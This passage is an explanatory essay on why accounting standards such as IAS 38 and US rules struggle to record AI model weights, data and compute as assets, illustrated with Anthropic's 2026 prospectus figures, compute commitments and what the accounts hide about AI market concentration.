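# Why accounting rules struggle to value data and model weights, and what that hides about AI concentration

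## What a balance sheet records and what counts as an asset

Financial accounts are the main public record of what a company owns, what it owes and how much it earns. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), part of the IFRS Foundation, writes the standards that companies in the European Union, the United Kingdom and much of the rest of the world follow in preparing their accounts. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the American standards.

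Accounting standards work well for factories and inventory but less well for frontier developers, the firms that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These firms depend on their trained models, data, access to computing power and staff, most of which never appear among their assets. Yet merger authorities, competition economists, national statisticians and lawmakers all use figures from company accounts to try to work out which firms are big, profitable or powerful. Whether the omissions mislead them depends on what the rules leave out and why.

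### One payment, two treatments

The balance sheet lists a company's assets and debts on a single date. The difference between the two is its equity. The income statement covers a period, usually a year or a quarter, and subtracts expenses from income to give profit. The notes explain both statements with text and further figures. Under the IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework*, which sets out the ideas behind the international standards, the notes also give information about assets and debts that the company has not recognised. Recognising an item means entering it on the balance sheet with an amount, so an item that appears only in the notes is not included in any total.

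Suppose a company pays $100 million in cash on 1 January to build software that it expects to use for four years. It can expense the payment by charging all of it against that year's profit. Cash and equity then both fall by $100 million, and the company records no asset. Or it can capitalise the payment by recording a $100 million asset in place of the cash, then charging $25 million a year against profit, which is called amortisation.

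| $ million | Charge if expensed | Asset at year end | Charge if capitalised | Asset at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| Year 2 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Year 3 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Year 4 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

Whether a company capitalises or expenses the spending, it pays the cash on the same day and the charges add up to $100 million. But a company that capitalises has to explain the asset's life and amortisation method in the notes to its accounts, while one that expenses may disclose only its yearly total for research and development, and nothing about what the money produced.

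The gap widens when spending repeats. If the company spends $100 million every January, both methods charge $100 million a year from the fourth year, so profits match. But at the end of each of those years, the balance sheet shows $150 million of software if the company capitalises its spending and none if it expenses it. If spending instead doubles each year, from $100 million in the first year to $800 million in the fourth, the fourth-year charge is $800 million under expensing and $375 million under capitalisation. By the end of that year, expensing leaves $850 million of software off the balance sheet. A fast-growing firm that expenses therefore looks less profitable and seems to have fewer assets than an identical firm that capitalises.

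### The tests for an asset

Under the international framework, an asset is an economic resource that a company controls now because of something that has already happened, such as a purchase. Any right that could bring in economic benefits counts as an economic resource. The benefits need not be likely, and the company need not have paid for the resource, so a gift can qualify. Control means the company can decide how to use the resource, collect the benefits, and keep others from doing either. Control usually comes from legal rights, but secrecy can be enough, as in the IFRS Foundation's example of unpatented know-how that a company is able to keep secret.

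That definition is broad, but the framework does not override individual standards, and the one for intangible assets is stricter. An intangible asset is an identifiable asset without physical substance, such as software, a patent or a database. The standard that covers these assets, the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 38 Intangible Assets* (2004), known as IAS 38, still uses an older definition of an asset, under which a company must expect benefits, not just have a chance of them. To recognise an intangible asset, the company has to show four things.

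The item must be identifiable, meaning that the company could separate it from the rest of the business and sell or license it, or that it arises from a contract or other legal right. A good reputation does not meet this test. The company must also control the item, meaning that it can obtain the benefits and restrict other people's access to them. A team of skilled researchers usually fails this test because employees can leave, and customer loyalty usually fails it too. Future benefits must be probable, and the company must be able to measure the item's cost reliably.

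### Research, development and the six conditions

For anything a company makes itself, IAS 38 adds a further hurdle. Research is original investigation in search of new scientific or technical knowledge. Development is the use of such knowledge to design a new or much improved product or process, before commercial use begins. Companies must always expense research. They must capitalise development, but only once they can demonstrate all of the following:

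1. It is technically feasible to finish the asset.
2. The company intends to finish it and then use or sell it.
3. The company is able to use or sell it.
4. The company can show how the asset will probably bring in benefits, for instance because a market exists for its output.
5. The company has the technical, financial and other resources to finish the job.
6. The company can reliably measure what it spends on the asset during development.

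A company that cannot tell where research stopped and development began must treat the whole project as research. It also cannot later turn costs it has already expensed into an asset. The IASB gives the example of a firm that spends 1,000 on a new production process in one year, 900 of it before 1 December, when the process first meets the conditions for recording an asset. The firm records an asset of 100, and the other 900 remains an expense however well the process turns out. According to the accountancy body ICAEW, companies expense most of the intangibles they generate themselves, and qualifying development is the exception. Each AI developer and its auditors must judge whether a training run qualifies.

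American rules are stricter. Companies must generally charge research and development to profit as they spend the money, and they cannot record it as an asset by meeting six conditions. The rule comes from FASB Statement No. 2, which the CFA Institute, a body for investment professionals, dates to 1974, five years before US manufacturing employment peaked.

Software has partial exemptions. A company starts capitalising software it builds for its own use once management has committed the funding and completion is probable, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *FASB Issues Standard to Improve Internal-Use Software Guidance*. The audit firm RSM adds that capitalisation cannot start while significant uncertainty about development remains, and that novel or unproven features are a sign of such uncertainty. The slightly perverse result is that a company can more easily record a new payroll system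 as an asset than a technical breakthrough. Software for sale falls under separate rules.

### Why buying changes the answer

A company that buys an intangible faces almost none of this. The IASB reasons that the price already reflects the buyer's view of how likely the benefits are, so it treats the probability test as met, and a cash price establishes the cost. In a takeover, the buyer also records the target's identifiable intangibles, including those the target itself never recognised, at fair value (roughly, what they would fetch in an orderly sale). It records any part of the price it cannot assign as goodwill.

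Assets that a company builds itself involve no such exchange. A company may never recognise brands or customer lists that it built itself, because the IASB holds that their cost cannot be separated from the cost of developing the business as a whole. A firm that bought its customer list might therefore record it at $50 million, while a firm that built an equally good list records nothing.

This creates a gap between book value and market value. Book value, or equity, is assets minus debts, while market value is the share price times the number of shares. A company with $500 million of recorded assets and $300 million of debts has a book value of $200 million. If investors pay $90 for each of its 10 million shares, its market value is $900 million. Neither figure is a mistake. The IFRS Foundation states that accounts are not designed to show what a company is worth, only to help investors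 and lenders estimate it.

Gary Anders reports in CPA Australia's magazine that the streaming service Spotify valued its intangible assets at €48 million in its 2024 accounts, against total assets of just over €12 billion. Anders also cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that A$1.6 trillion of assets is effectively missing from the accounts of Australia's 100 largest listed companies.

Market value minus book value does not give the price of a company's unrecorded data and software. The IASB notes in IAS 38 that many factors can affect this difference, and that it does not represent the cost of intangible assets the company controls. The $700 million gap in the example above could reflect unrecorded software, but it could equally reflect hopes for products that do not exist yet or an expectation that the firm will face little competition.

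A company also cannot close the gap by raising the recorded value of its assets. IAS 38 allows revaluation only for intangibles that the company has already recognised and that trade in an active market, which excludes anything unique.

### The case for expensing

Defenders of these rules usually argue that an auditor can check a project's cost against invoices, while its future benefit can only be forecast. Under the IFRS Foundation's framework, an asset stays off the balance sheet if any estimate of its value would be too uncertain to be useful.

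A manager could also manipulate the accounts to raise this year's profit. They could decide that a project became feasible in March instead of October, and so capitalise seven more months of spending. Or they could extend the estimated life of the $100 million software from four years to eight, which would cut the yearly charge from $25 million to $12.5 million even though the software hadn't changed.

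The first half of this defence is weaker than it looks. Payroll records and supplier invoices make the cost of an in-house project about as easy to check as the price of a purchase, and the IASB accepts that companies can often measure such costs reliably. But outsiders cannot check whether the money produced anything. A purchase gives some evidence that it did, because a buyer risked its own money, while an internal project has only management's word behind it. The argument therefore rests on uncertainty and the risk of manipulation.

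Investors seem to accept that companies expense the cost of developing their own intangibles instead of recording it as an asset. IFRS Foundation staff held 22 in-depth discussions with equity analysts for *Exploring user information needs* (2026) and tested the idea of capitalising all these development costs, which would put them on the balance sheet. Most analysts preferred better disclosure, citing concerns about judgement, auditability, earnings management and comparability between companies. Credit analysts, who focus on whether a borrower can repay, also leaned towards expensing. Some users of accounts already reverse capitalisation in their own models.

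By contrast, Anders cites CPA Australia research in which investors supported wider reporting of intangibles in financial statements, provided that standardised ways of measuring them could be established. That condition is important because the dispute is largely about whether such methods are possible.

Critics can also draw on the framework. Under it, leaving out an asset makes the balance sheet less complete, prudence does not permit understating assets, and expensing something the company has not yet used up can wrongly suggest that its position has worsened. The analysts complained that they struggle to compare firms that grow by acquisition with firms that grow on their own. On AI and data, they wanted to know how much companies spend, how they classify that spending and what long-term cloud commitments they have signed, but had little interest in a separate valuation.

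These views come from professionals who value whole businesses from cash-flow forecasts and use the accounts mainly as a starting point and a check. A merger authority, by contrast, may apply a threshold directly to a reported figure. The IFRS Foundation says that regulators may find accounts useful but that companies do not primarily prepare them for regulators. The defence of expensing is therefore that it is useful to investors and lenders.

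The rules may still change. The IASB decided on 19 November 2026, by twelve votes out of thirteen, to begin a targeted review of recognition under IAS 38 alongside work on better disclosure, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Intangible Assets* (2026) project page. In the United States, the FASB voted on 13 May against taking up a project on research and development, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Innovation Accounting Project Tabled for Now by US Board* (2026).

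### Data, model weights and compute

A data resource is a set of digitally recorded observations, such as search logs or medical scans, that a firm can use, license or sell. Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how an AI model behaves. They can be stored as a very large file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Compute is the chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run models. Unlike data and weights, which are intangible, compute is physical, though many developers rent it.

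Accounting works best for assets like a lathe. A lathe sits in one workshop, wears out at a rate its owner can estimate from earlier lathes, and does a job whose value the owner can roughly isolate.

Unlike a lathe, weights and data are easy to copy, so a firm that hands over a copy still has the original. If a thief copies them, the firm keeps its files but loses the part of their value that came from nobody else having them. This makes control harder to judge. In the IFRS Foundation's *Potential changes to the definition and some aspects of recognition requirements* (2025), staff cited ease of replication as one reason why intangibles might need their own guidance. It can also be unclear who holds the rights to data, especially when it is publicly available.

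The useful lives of data and model weights are also hard to estimate. Weights do not wear out, but they can lose much of their commercial value on the day a competitor releases a better model. Companies and accountants told the IFRS Foundation's staff that AI models have relatively short useful lives, and that constant updating makes it hard to say when a model is complete and amortisation should start. A dataset may stay useful for months or for decades, and its owner may not know how long it will last.

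Joint use is another difficulty. Weights generate no revenue without compute to run them, and one dataset can be used to train many models. When a customer pays $20 for a month of a chatbot, no one can observe how much of that revenue came from the data and how much from the chips. Any split is an allocation, and the framework acknowledges that such allocations can be subjective and arbitrary. Chips have an invoice and a location, but they pose some of the same difficulties because they too can become outdated quickly and their value to a developer depends on the models that run on them.

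The staff's initial view in 2025 was that AI and data did not need separate study, because the problems closely resemble those of cloud computing and of software built in short, repeated cycles. That is plausible for the bookkeeping questions, but it does not settle who ends up with power over the technology, which the staff were not trying to answer.

### Concentration and three meanings of control

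Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, a resource or a capability. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in percent. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Ten equal firms give 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. If the two smallest of the four firms merge, the index rises to 3,400, because their combined share of 30 percent adds 900 instead of 500. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

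The index depends on what the shares measure. Economists often use sales, which they can take from company accounts. Suppose that the same four firms hold 70, 20, 5 and 5 percent of the compute suitable for training large models. The index for compute is then 5,350. Both figures are correct, but someone who sees only the sales figure would badly overestimate how many firms could train the next model.

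The word "control" causes similar trouble because accountants, competition lawyers and people who worry about AI use it differently. In accounting, only one company can control a resource at a time. When one company controls another, the parent combines the subsidiary's assets and debts with its own in a single set of accounts, which accountants call consolidation.

Competition law sets a lower threshold for influence than accounting rules do. The test under European Union merger rules is "decisive influence" over another firm, and British authorities can intervene at "material influence", which a minority shareholding may confer. An investor can therefore have enough influence to interest a merger authority while its accounts show only an investment and none of the other firm's assets or debts.

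Practical power is the ability to decide who can run or train a model. It comes from having the weights, access to compute and the people who know how to use both, and several parties can hold it at once. For example, a cloud company might store a developer's weights on its servers and supply most of the developer's chips. In accounting terms, the weights are not the cloud company's asset, because it only holds them for someone else. It may also own no shares in the developer, which could leave a merger authority with nothing to review. But if it cut off the chips, the developer might be unable to train its next model until it found another supplier.

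## Trained models in Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of AI models, filed on 26 October 2026 to list its shares on Nasdaq. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), included accounts up to the end of June. A week later, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) extended them to the end of September. The interim figures are unaudited, but they show roughly what happens to the cost of training a frontier model once a developer has paid it.

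### Revenue, research and compute

Anthropic began selling commercially in 2023 and took in $41 million that year. Its revenue rose to $386 million in 2024 and almost $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. The 2026 results below come from the same article, from Franzen (2026), *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, and from *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra.

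| $ billion, 2026 | January to June | July to September | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.29 | 16.96 | 33.24 |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | 8.95 | 9.86 | 18.81 |
| Operating loss | 0.69 | 0.57 | 1.26 |
| Loss from revaluing notes and similar financing | 72.39 | 21.94 | 94.32 |
| Net loss | 80.75 | 23.29 | 104.04 |

Anthropic's operating result, which excludes financing, is close to zero and can easily switch between profit and loss. It was a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost more than its multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

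Research and development cost Anthropic $9.74 billion in the first half of the year, according to figures that the magazine *Research & Development World* published alongside Buntz's *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (2026). That is 57 percent of operating expenses. The size of the charge suggests that Anthropic expensed most of its training, as American rules generally require. Anthropic may still have capitalised some software, which would appear on the balance sheet instead.

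If none of the $9.74 billion in research spending went on sales, marketing or partnerships, between $4.9 billion and $8.95 billion of it was compute. Franzen divides the same $17 billion of operating expenses into $8.95 billion for compute and infrastructure, $3.15 billion for personnel, and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships, which leaves about $1.7 billion for everything else. The research figure must overlap with these categories, because adding it to those three amounts would give $25 billion. Even if all the personnel costs and the remaining $1.7 billion went on research, they would cover only $4.9 billion of it, so at least another $4.9 billion must have been compute. The upper limit is the full $8.95 billion spent on compute and infrastructure.

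Even this range is not the cost of a model, because research compute spending also covers small experiments and abandoned runs. The compute line in the table combines the cost of research with the cost of answering customers' requests. Sacra warns that comparing this line with revenue therefore does not give a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $433 million in 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI. With spending growing fourfold each year, the choice between expensing and capitalising matters far more than it would for a firm with steady costs.

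### Book value and a $1.75 trillion company

Almost all of the $104 billion net loss came from investors valuing Anthropic more highly. The company had raised money partly through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, and it records these notes at fair value. When the company's valuation rises, the shares that noteholders will receive are worth more, so Anthropic records a larger debt and charges the increase against profit.

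Suppose a developer issues convertible notes for $10 billion, and its valuation then rises until the notes are worth $50 billion. The developer reports a $40 billion loss. When the notes convert, the $50 billion debt becomes equity. After subtracting the earlier loss, equity is $10 billion higher than before the developer issued the notes, which equals the cash it received. The loss used no cash, but it was real for the existing shareholders, who gave up a larger stake in the company than they would have by selling shares later.

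If investors raised their valuation because the developer had trained a better model, the improvement enters the accounts only as a bigger debt, since the developer cannot record a matching gain on the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, dismisses the loss on the grounds that the notes are in effect already converted, and points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its operations also brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. A ranking of AI developers by net profit would put Anthropic near the bottom for reasons that have little to do with its business.

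The same logic gives a rough ceiling for book value after the listing. Once the notes have converted to shares, equity should be about what investors have paid in, minus the losses from running the business. Rijo reports that investors had paid in $141.1 billion by 30 June. The share sale in November raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Even if all of that went to the company, the total is about $222 billion, not counting any shares issued for things other than cash. The Associated Press put Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading at roughly $1.75 trillion, nearly eight times as much.

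Balance sheets measure cash better than anything else a frontier developer needs. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, so its total assets were at least that much. Those holdings would cover more than three years of compute at the third quarter's rate, although Anthropic has also signed purchase commitments and leases several times as large.

Capitalising all of Anthropic's first-half research would have closed little of the gap of about $1.5 trillion. It would have added at most $9.74 billion of assets, or about 0.6 percent of the company's later market value. Profit is much more sensitive to how research is treated. If Anthropic had capitalised only a tenth of that research, $974 million, and spread it over two years, about $244 million of it would have counted as an expense in the half-year. The reported operating loss of $693 million would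 have become a profit of about $37 million, before any charges for earlier years' research.

### The software route under American rules

American companies must expense research and development, so a developer that wanted to capitalise training would have to argue that a model is software. Customers usually use Claude over the internet and never receive a copy of the weights. American standards classify software that customers can use only through a hosting service as internal-use software, even though the company sells access to it. The more lenient rules for internal-use software might therefore apply, if weights count as software. The FASB wrote those rules with programmer-written code in mind, and weights are billions of numbers produced by training.

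The older version of these rules divides a project into stages. A company expenses the preliminary stage, when it compares options, then capitalises much of the coding and testing, then expenses maintenance after launch. Training fits these stages badly because a developer may learn what its model can do only by training it, which makes the most expensive step both exploration and construction.

In September 2025 the FASB issued an amendment, ASU 2025-06, that removes the stages but keeps the test of committed funding and probable completion. A project fails that test while its development is significantly uncertain. Signs of such uncertainty include novel or unproven features, and performance requirements that the company keeps revising. Companies must apply the amendment in financial years that begin after 15 December 2027, but can adopt it earlier.

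For a frontier developer, the amendment replaces an awkward question about stages with a more direct obstacle. A model meant to outperform every existing one is novel by design, and the developer cannot resolve the uncertainty until it has tested the trained model, by which time it has spent most of the money. A company that fine-tunes an existing model to sort invoices, training it a little further on its own examples, would have a much easier case.

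American rules further complicate the accounting for models that a developer uses in its own laboratory. They treat the cost of building software for a particular research project as a research cost, even if the software could later do other things. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI. The more directly a developer builds a model to improve AI, the weaker its case for treating the model as ordinary internal-use software.

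### Applying IAS 38 to a training run

A developer that reports under international standards must capitalise development costs once it meets the six conditions in IAS 38. The best evidence on how companies apply those conditions to AI is the IASB's *Other potential test cases, including data resources* (2026), a staff paper for the board's January meeting. Most of the companies the staff consulted build applications on other firms' models, so what they told the staff applies to frontier training only by analogy.

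Accountancy firms and companies told the staff that they typically expense the costs of building AI applications. They can't show until late in a project that the application is technically feasible and will probably bring in benefits. Most said the amounts were still small. A few were content to expense them for now but might want to capitalise them as spending grows and looks more like long-term investment.

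The timing problem should be worse for a frontier model. Suppose a developer spends $800 million on the main training run, tests the model and concludes that it is good enough to sell, then spends $60 million on final adjustments. If the developer has met the other conditions by the time it reaches that conclusion, it can capitalise only the $60 million, because IAS 38 does not let a company later recognise past expenses as an asset.

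A developer could reply that it knew earlier, because researchers can often predict from smaller runs how a large model's average error will fall as they add compute. That might support a claim of technical feasibility before the main run starts. It is much weaker evidence of future benefits, because customers pay for particular abilities and compare the model with what competitors are selling at the time. A developer reproducing a type of model that already sells well could probably meet both conditions sooner. The slightly perverse result would be that the follower records a larger asset than the firm it copied.

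#### The bar on "training activities"

Paragraph 69(b) of IAS 38 requires companies to expense spending on "training activities". A few people asked IASB staff whether this covers training an AI system, given that such training does produce future benefits.

Read literally, the prohibition might cover model training. But the paragraph concerns spending that brings benefits without creating a recognisable asset, and it lists training next to advertising and relocation. Employee training fits that description because the skills belong to people who can resign, whereas training a model produces a file that the developer can keep secret, copy and license. If the file passes the tests for an intangible asset, the reason for the prohibition does not apply to it. The staff left the question for the board's wider review of recognition, which the board has since decided to begin. Even a favourable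 answer would change little for frontier models unless the timing problem were also resolved.

#### One model or several?

A developer has to decide what the asset is before it can capitalise a model. Accountants call this the unit of account, the item to which they assign a cost, a useful life and, if it fails, a write-down. The companies and accountancy firms that IASB staff consulted were unsure whether the asset in an AI application is the application itself, the data behind it or both. Some asked whether it might be the process that generates the outputs.

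Anthropic's products show why it is hard to decide what counts as a single asset. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 use the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, according to Sacra. Suppose a developer spends $600 million on one underlying model and $50 million on each of two versions, then withdraws one version after six months. If the underlying model is a separate asset, the write-down is at most $50 million. If each version is an asset that includes half of the shared cost, the write-down could be as much as $350 million, even though the developer still has the same underlying weights.

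Every few weeks, the developer has to decide again whether an update is maintenance, which it expenses, or an enhancement that might qualify for capitalisation. Some of the people consulted expected frequent updates to mean short useful lives, but one member of a company forum that advises the board suggested that an AI system might gain value over time. That could happen if the system improves as people use it, but fixed weights cannot improve by themselves.

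#### No separate test case

The test cases for the review of IAS 38 included cloud computing and agile software development, in which programmers build and release software in short cycles. The staff kept to their 2025 view and advised against adding AI. They compared an AI system's ability to learn with the continual improvements that agile programmers make. They also thought AI was changing too quickly to supply a typical set of facts, and proposed using it as an example within the other test cases.

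Many members of the board's advisory groups agreed. Others, mainly from Asia and Oceania, thought that AI's self-learning and much faster upgrades created problems that ordinary software does not have. The staff are probably right about bookkeeping for the typical company, which adapts someone else's model and has small costs. Their comparison is less convincing for a frontier developer, which may commit hundreds of millions of dollars to one training run before it finds out whether the model works, whereas agile programmers can usually tell within weeks whether a feature does.

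Like the analysts in the IFRS Foundation's interviews, the investors whose views reached the staff mostly wanted better disclosure rather than more AI assets on balance sheets. They wanted to know how much companies spend on AI, how they fund it, how much control they have over the assets and how they decide what to capitalise. Users of insurers' accounts complained that companies describe their AI projects at length without separating the spending from other costs. Some accepted that companies would consider some of this information commercially sensitive.

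For a frontier developer, the most useful disclosure might be a split of compute between training, other research and serving customers. That would narrow the $4.9 billion to $8.95 billion range above to a single figure without requiring anyone to estimate what a model is worth. Developers would have a reason to object, because it would also show competitors how much they are spending on their next model.

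### A capitalised model, worked through

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training in its first year, $3 billion in its second and $9 billion in its third. It could expense all of this spending. If the rules let it capitalise the full amount instead, it could spread each year's spending evenly over two or four years, starting in the year it spent the money.

| $ billion | Charge if expensed | Charge, two-year life | Asset, two-year life | Charge, four-year life | Asset, four-year life |
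|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Year 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Year 3 | 9 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.25 | 8.5 |

With a two-year life, the third-year charge is $6 billion, half of the $9 billion plus half of the $3 billion. The other half of the $9 billion, or $4.5 billion, remains as an asset. With a four-year life, the charge is $3.25 billion, a quarter of each year's spending. The remaining asset is $8.5 billion, with $0.25 billion from the first year, $1.5 billion from the second and $6.75 billion from the third.

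With earnings of $7 billion before training costs in the third year, the developer would report a $2 billion loss if it expensed those costs immediately, a $1 billion profit if it spread them over two years and a $3.75 billion profit if it spread them over four. Its models, customers and bank balance would be the same in all three cases.

The $4.5 billion and $8.5 billion figures show how much past spending the developer has not yet charged to profit, not what the models are worth. If the third-year model is worth $50 billion, the recorded asset stays the same, because it cannot exceed cost. If a competitor releases something better and cheaper in January, the developer may have to write the asset down, but only after its managers have estimated how much the old model can still earn. A brilliant model and a mediocre one are first recorded at the same amount if they cost the same to train,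 and a method that halves the cost of training also halves the recorded asset.

A competition economist could not use capitalised training costs to measure who has the best models. If every company used the same useful life for its models, those costs would roughly indicate who had recently spent the most, but the yearly research expense already does that without requiring a guess about how long a model will last.

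### Judging each model as its own investment

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that an AI developer's yearly profit gives the wrong impression of its business. In an August 2025 interview with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, he gave an example with simplified numbers. A developer spends $100 million training a model in one year, and the model brings in $200 million the next. In that second year, the developer also spends $1 billion training a successor, which brings in $2 billion in the third year, when the developer spends $10 billion on another model.

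The company loses $100 million in the first year, $800 million in the second and $8 billion in the third. Yet each model released so far has earned twice its training cost, before counting the cost of serving customers. Amodei suggested treating each model as a separate company, in which case the first two are profitable.

In accounting terms, this is an argument for capitalising each model and charging its cost in the year when it earns revenue. The second year would then show a $100 million profit and the third a $1 billion profit. The two methods give the same profit once training spending stops growing. If the third model brings in $20 billion in year four and the developer spends another $10 billion on training that year, both show a $10 billion profit.

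Anthropic's figures allow a crude test of Amodei's view, by comparing revenue with compute expense a year earlier. Revenue of $386 million in 2024 was less than the compute expense of $433 million in 2023, so by this measure the early models did not earn back even their computing expense. But revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 7.6 times the $4.38 billion compute expense of the same months in 2025. Even if all of the $18.8 billion of compute in 2026 had gone on serving customers, $14.4 billion of revenue would have remained. That money also had to pay for staff, sales and everything else, however, and the compute figures for 2025 include serving customers as well as training. The figures therefore support Amodei's view but do not isolate the return on any single model.

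Epoch AI researchers tried to do that for a competitor in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026). They estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 earned more than it cost to run, but not enough during its few months as OpenAI's leading model to recover the research and development behind it. A model with a healthy margin can therefore be a poor investment if it is replaced too soon. Amodei's example leaves out this possibility because it assumes a full year of sales for each model, regardless of what a competitor does in the meantime.

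The usual reply to Amodei is that a developer cannot stop training new models. If customers leave for a better model within months, part of the spending on a successor is a cost of keeping existing revenue, and calling the old model profitable without counting that cost is misleading. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its competitors unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Sacra describes companies that use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new releases change which model does it best. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

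The strength of this reply depends on what would happen to revenue if a developer skipped a generation. The third quarter of 2026 is weak evidence that revenue would not fall immediately. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had slipped relative to competitors' that quarter, yet its revenue rose 47 percent, after rising 144 percent in the previous quarter. But Anthropic kept releasing models throughout, so nobody has seen what happens when a leading developer stops.

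The cost of training the next model matters more for concentration than the dispute about profit. In Amodei's example, a newcomer in the third year needs $10 billion to compete, whether the incumbent reports an $8 billion loss or a $1 billion profit. The loss would show that the incumbent can find investors willing to fund a $10 billion training run, which very few firms can do. But it might make the market look competitive, because economists normally expect firms with market power to earn high profits.

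### Openly released weights

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. American companies such as Fireworks run it for paying customers, and the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5, according to Sacra.

Such a model could pass most of the tests in IAS 38. Its developer can identify the file, measure what training cost and perhaps point to revenue from selling access to it. The control test is harder to pass, because the developer cannot take back copies once thousands of people have them. The IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework* says that know-how in the public domain is typically not a company's asset, since everyone else can use it too.

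A developer that publishes its weights might keep some control through the licence. If the licence lets anyone use and resell the weights, the developer can exclude people from almost nothing. A developer that requires large commercial users to pay still has a right it can try to enforce, provided that courts accept that copyright or contract law protects weights. In that case the asset would be the right to collect fees. A developer might also keep its weights secret for six months before publishing them. It would control the model until the release date, so any useful life it chose should probably end then.

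The developer may still profit from publishing by selling hosting, attracting researchers or making its other products more popular. These benefit the business as a whole, much as a good reputation does, and the developer cannot record them as an intangible asset. It also keeps whatever it did not publish, such as its training data and training code.

Publishing weights spreads practical power, though unevenly. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, more than any single AI chip can hold in memory, so running it requires an expensive cluster. Companies that have one can use the model without Moonshot's permission. By contrast, a customer of a closed model loses access when its contract ends, as one company told IASB staff about the model it rents. Yet a developer that expensed its training would record nothing for its weights, whether it was the only firm that could run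 them or had given them to everyone.

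## Compute contracts that are signed but not yet on the balance sheet

A developer that expenses its training at least reports the money once it has spent it. But it can reserve years of computing capacity before it records any asset, debt or expense. It does this through a compute commitment, which is an agreement to pay for future capacity as a service, a purchase or a lease.

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By 30 June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun and about $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Six months earlier, the leases had totaled $50.2 billion and the purchase commitments $54.6 billion. The company's equipment spending was therefore a tiny fraction of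 what it had committed to spend.

Anthropic signs contracts early because it is short of compute. It told investors that customers want more than it can supply, and that it has underestimated its needs before. Dario Amodei has said that too little capacity sends customers to competitors, while too much could leave the company unable to pay. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), he said that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile.

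### Why the published totals differ

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to just over $900 billion. The totals differ mainly because journalists added up different contracts on different dates.

Reuters took the lowest figure from a confidential draft of the prospectus in September. KSL carried the story as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which breaks the total into $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion of leases related to the chip designer Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI and more than $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD. The first four make up about 80 percent of the total, which matches the share that Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

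Within two days of the prospectus becoming public, writers had published several more totals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) added $417 billion of agreements to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chip capacity for 2028 to 2031. Anthropic leaves that estimate out of its own table of commitments. Forlini also dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which seems inconsistent with the roughly $105 billion that Anthropic had signed by then. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Mowshowitz put the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

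Anthropic had left its own total blank. On 2 November it filled in $895.4 billion, which covers purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after 30 September, Rijo reports. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion.

No two of these numbers can safely be added together. Global Data Center Hub warns that the prospectus's measures overlap, and the financing creates more chances of double counting. Forlini reports $125.2 billion of rent on new five-year leases, which should already be included in the $895.4 billion. Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic money to pay rent on chips, so adding the loan to the rent would double the apparent cost of those chips. And if a cloud company rents a building to serve Anthropic, the cloud company's lease and Anthropic's purchase commitment both reflect the use of the same building.

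### Which contracts Anthropic could cancel

The contracts differ greatly in how firmly they bind Anthropic. The amounts below for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), which uses the 2 November amendment. The Broadcom figure is from the September draft, and the SpaceX figure, which covers the contracts for xAI's computing capacity, is from the October prospectus.

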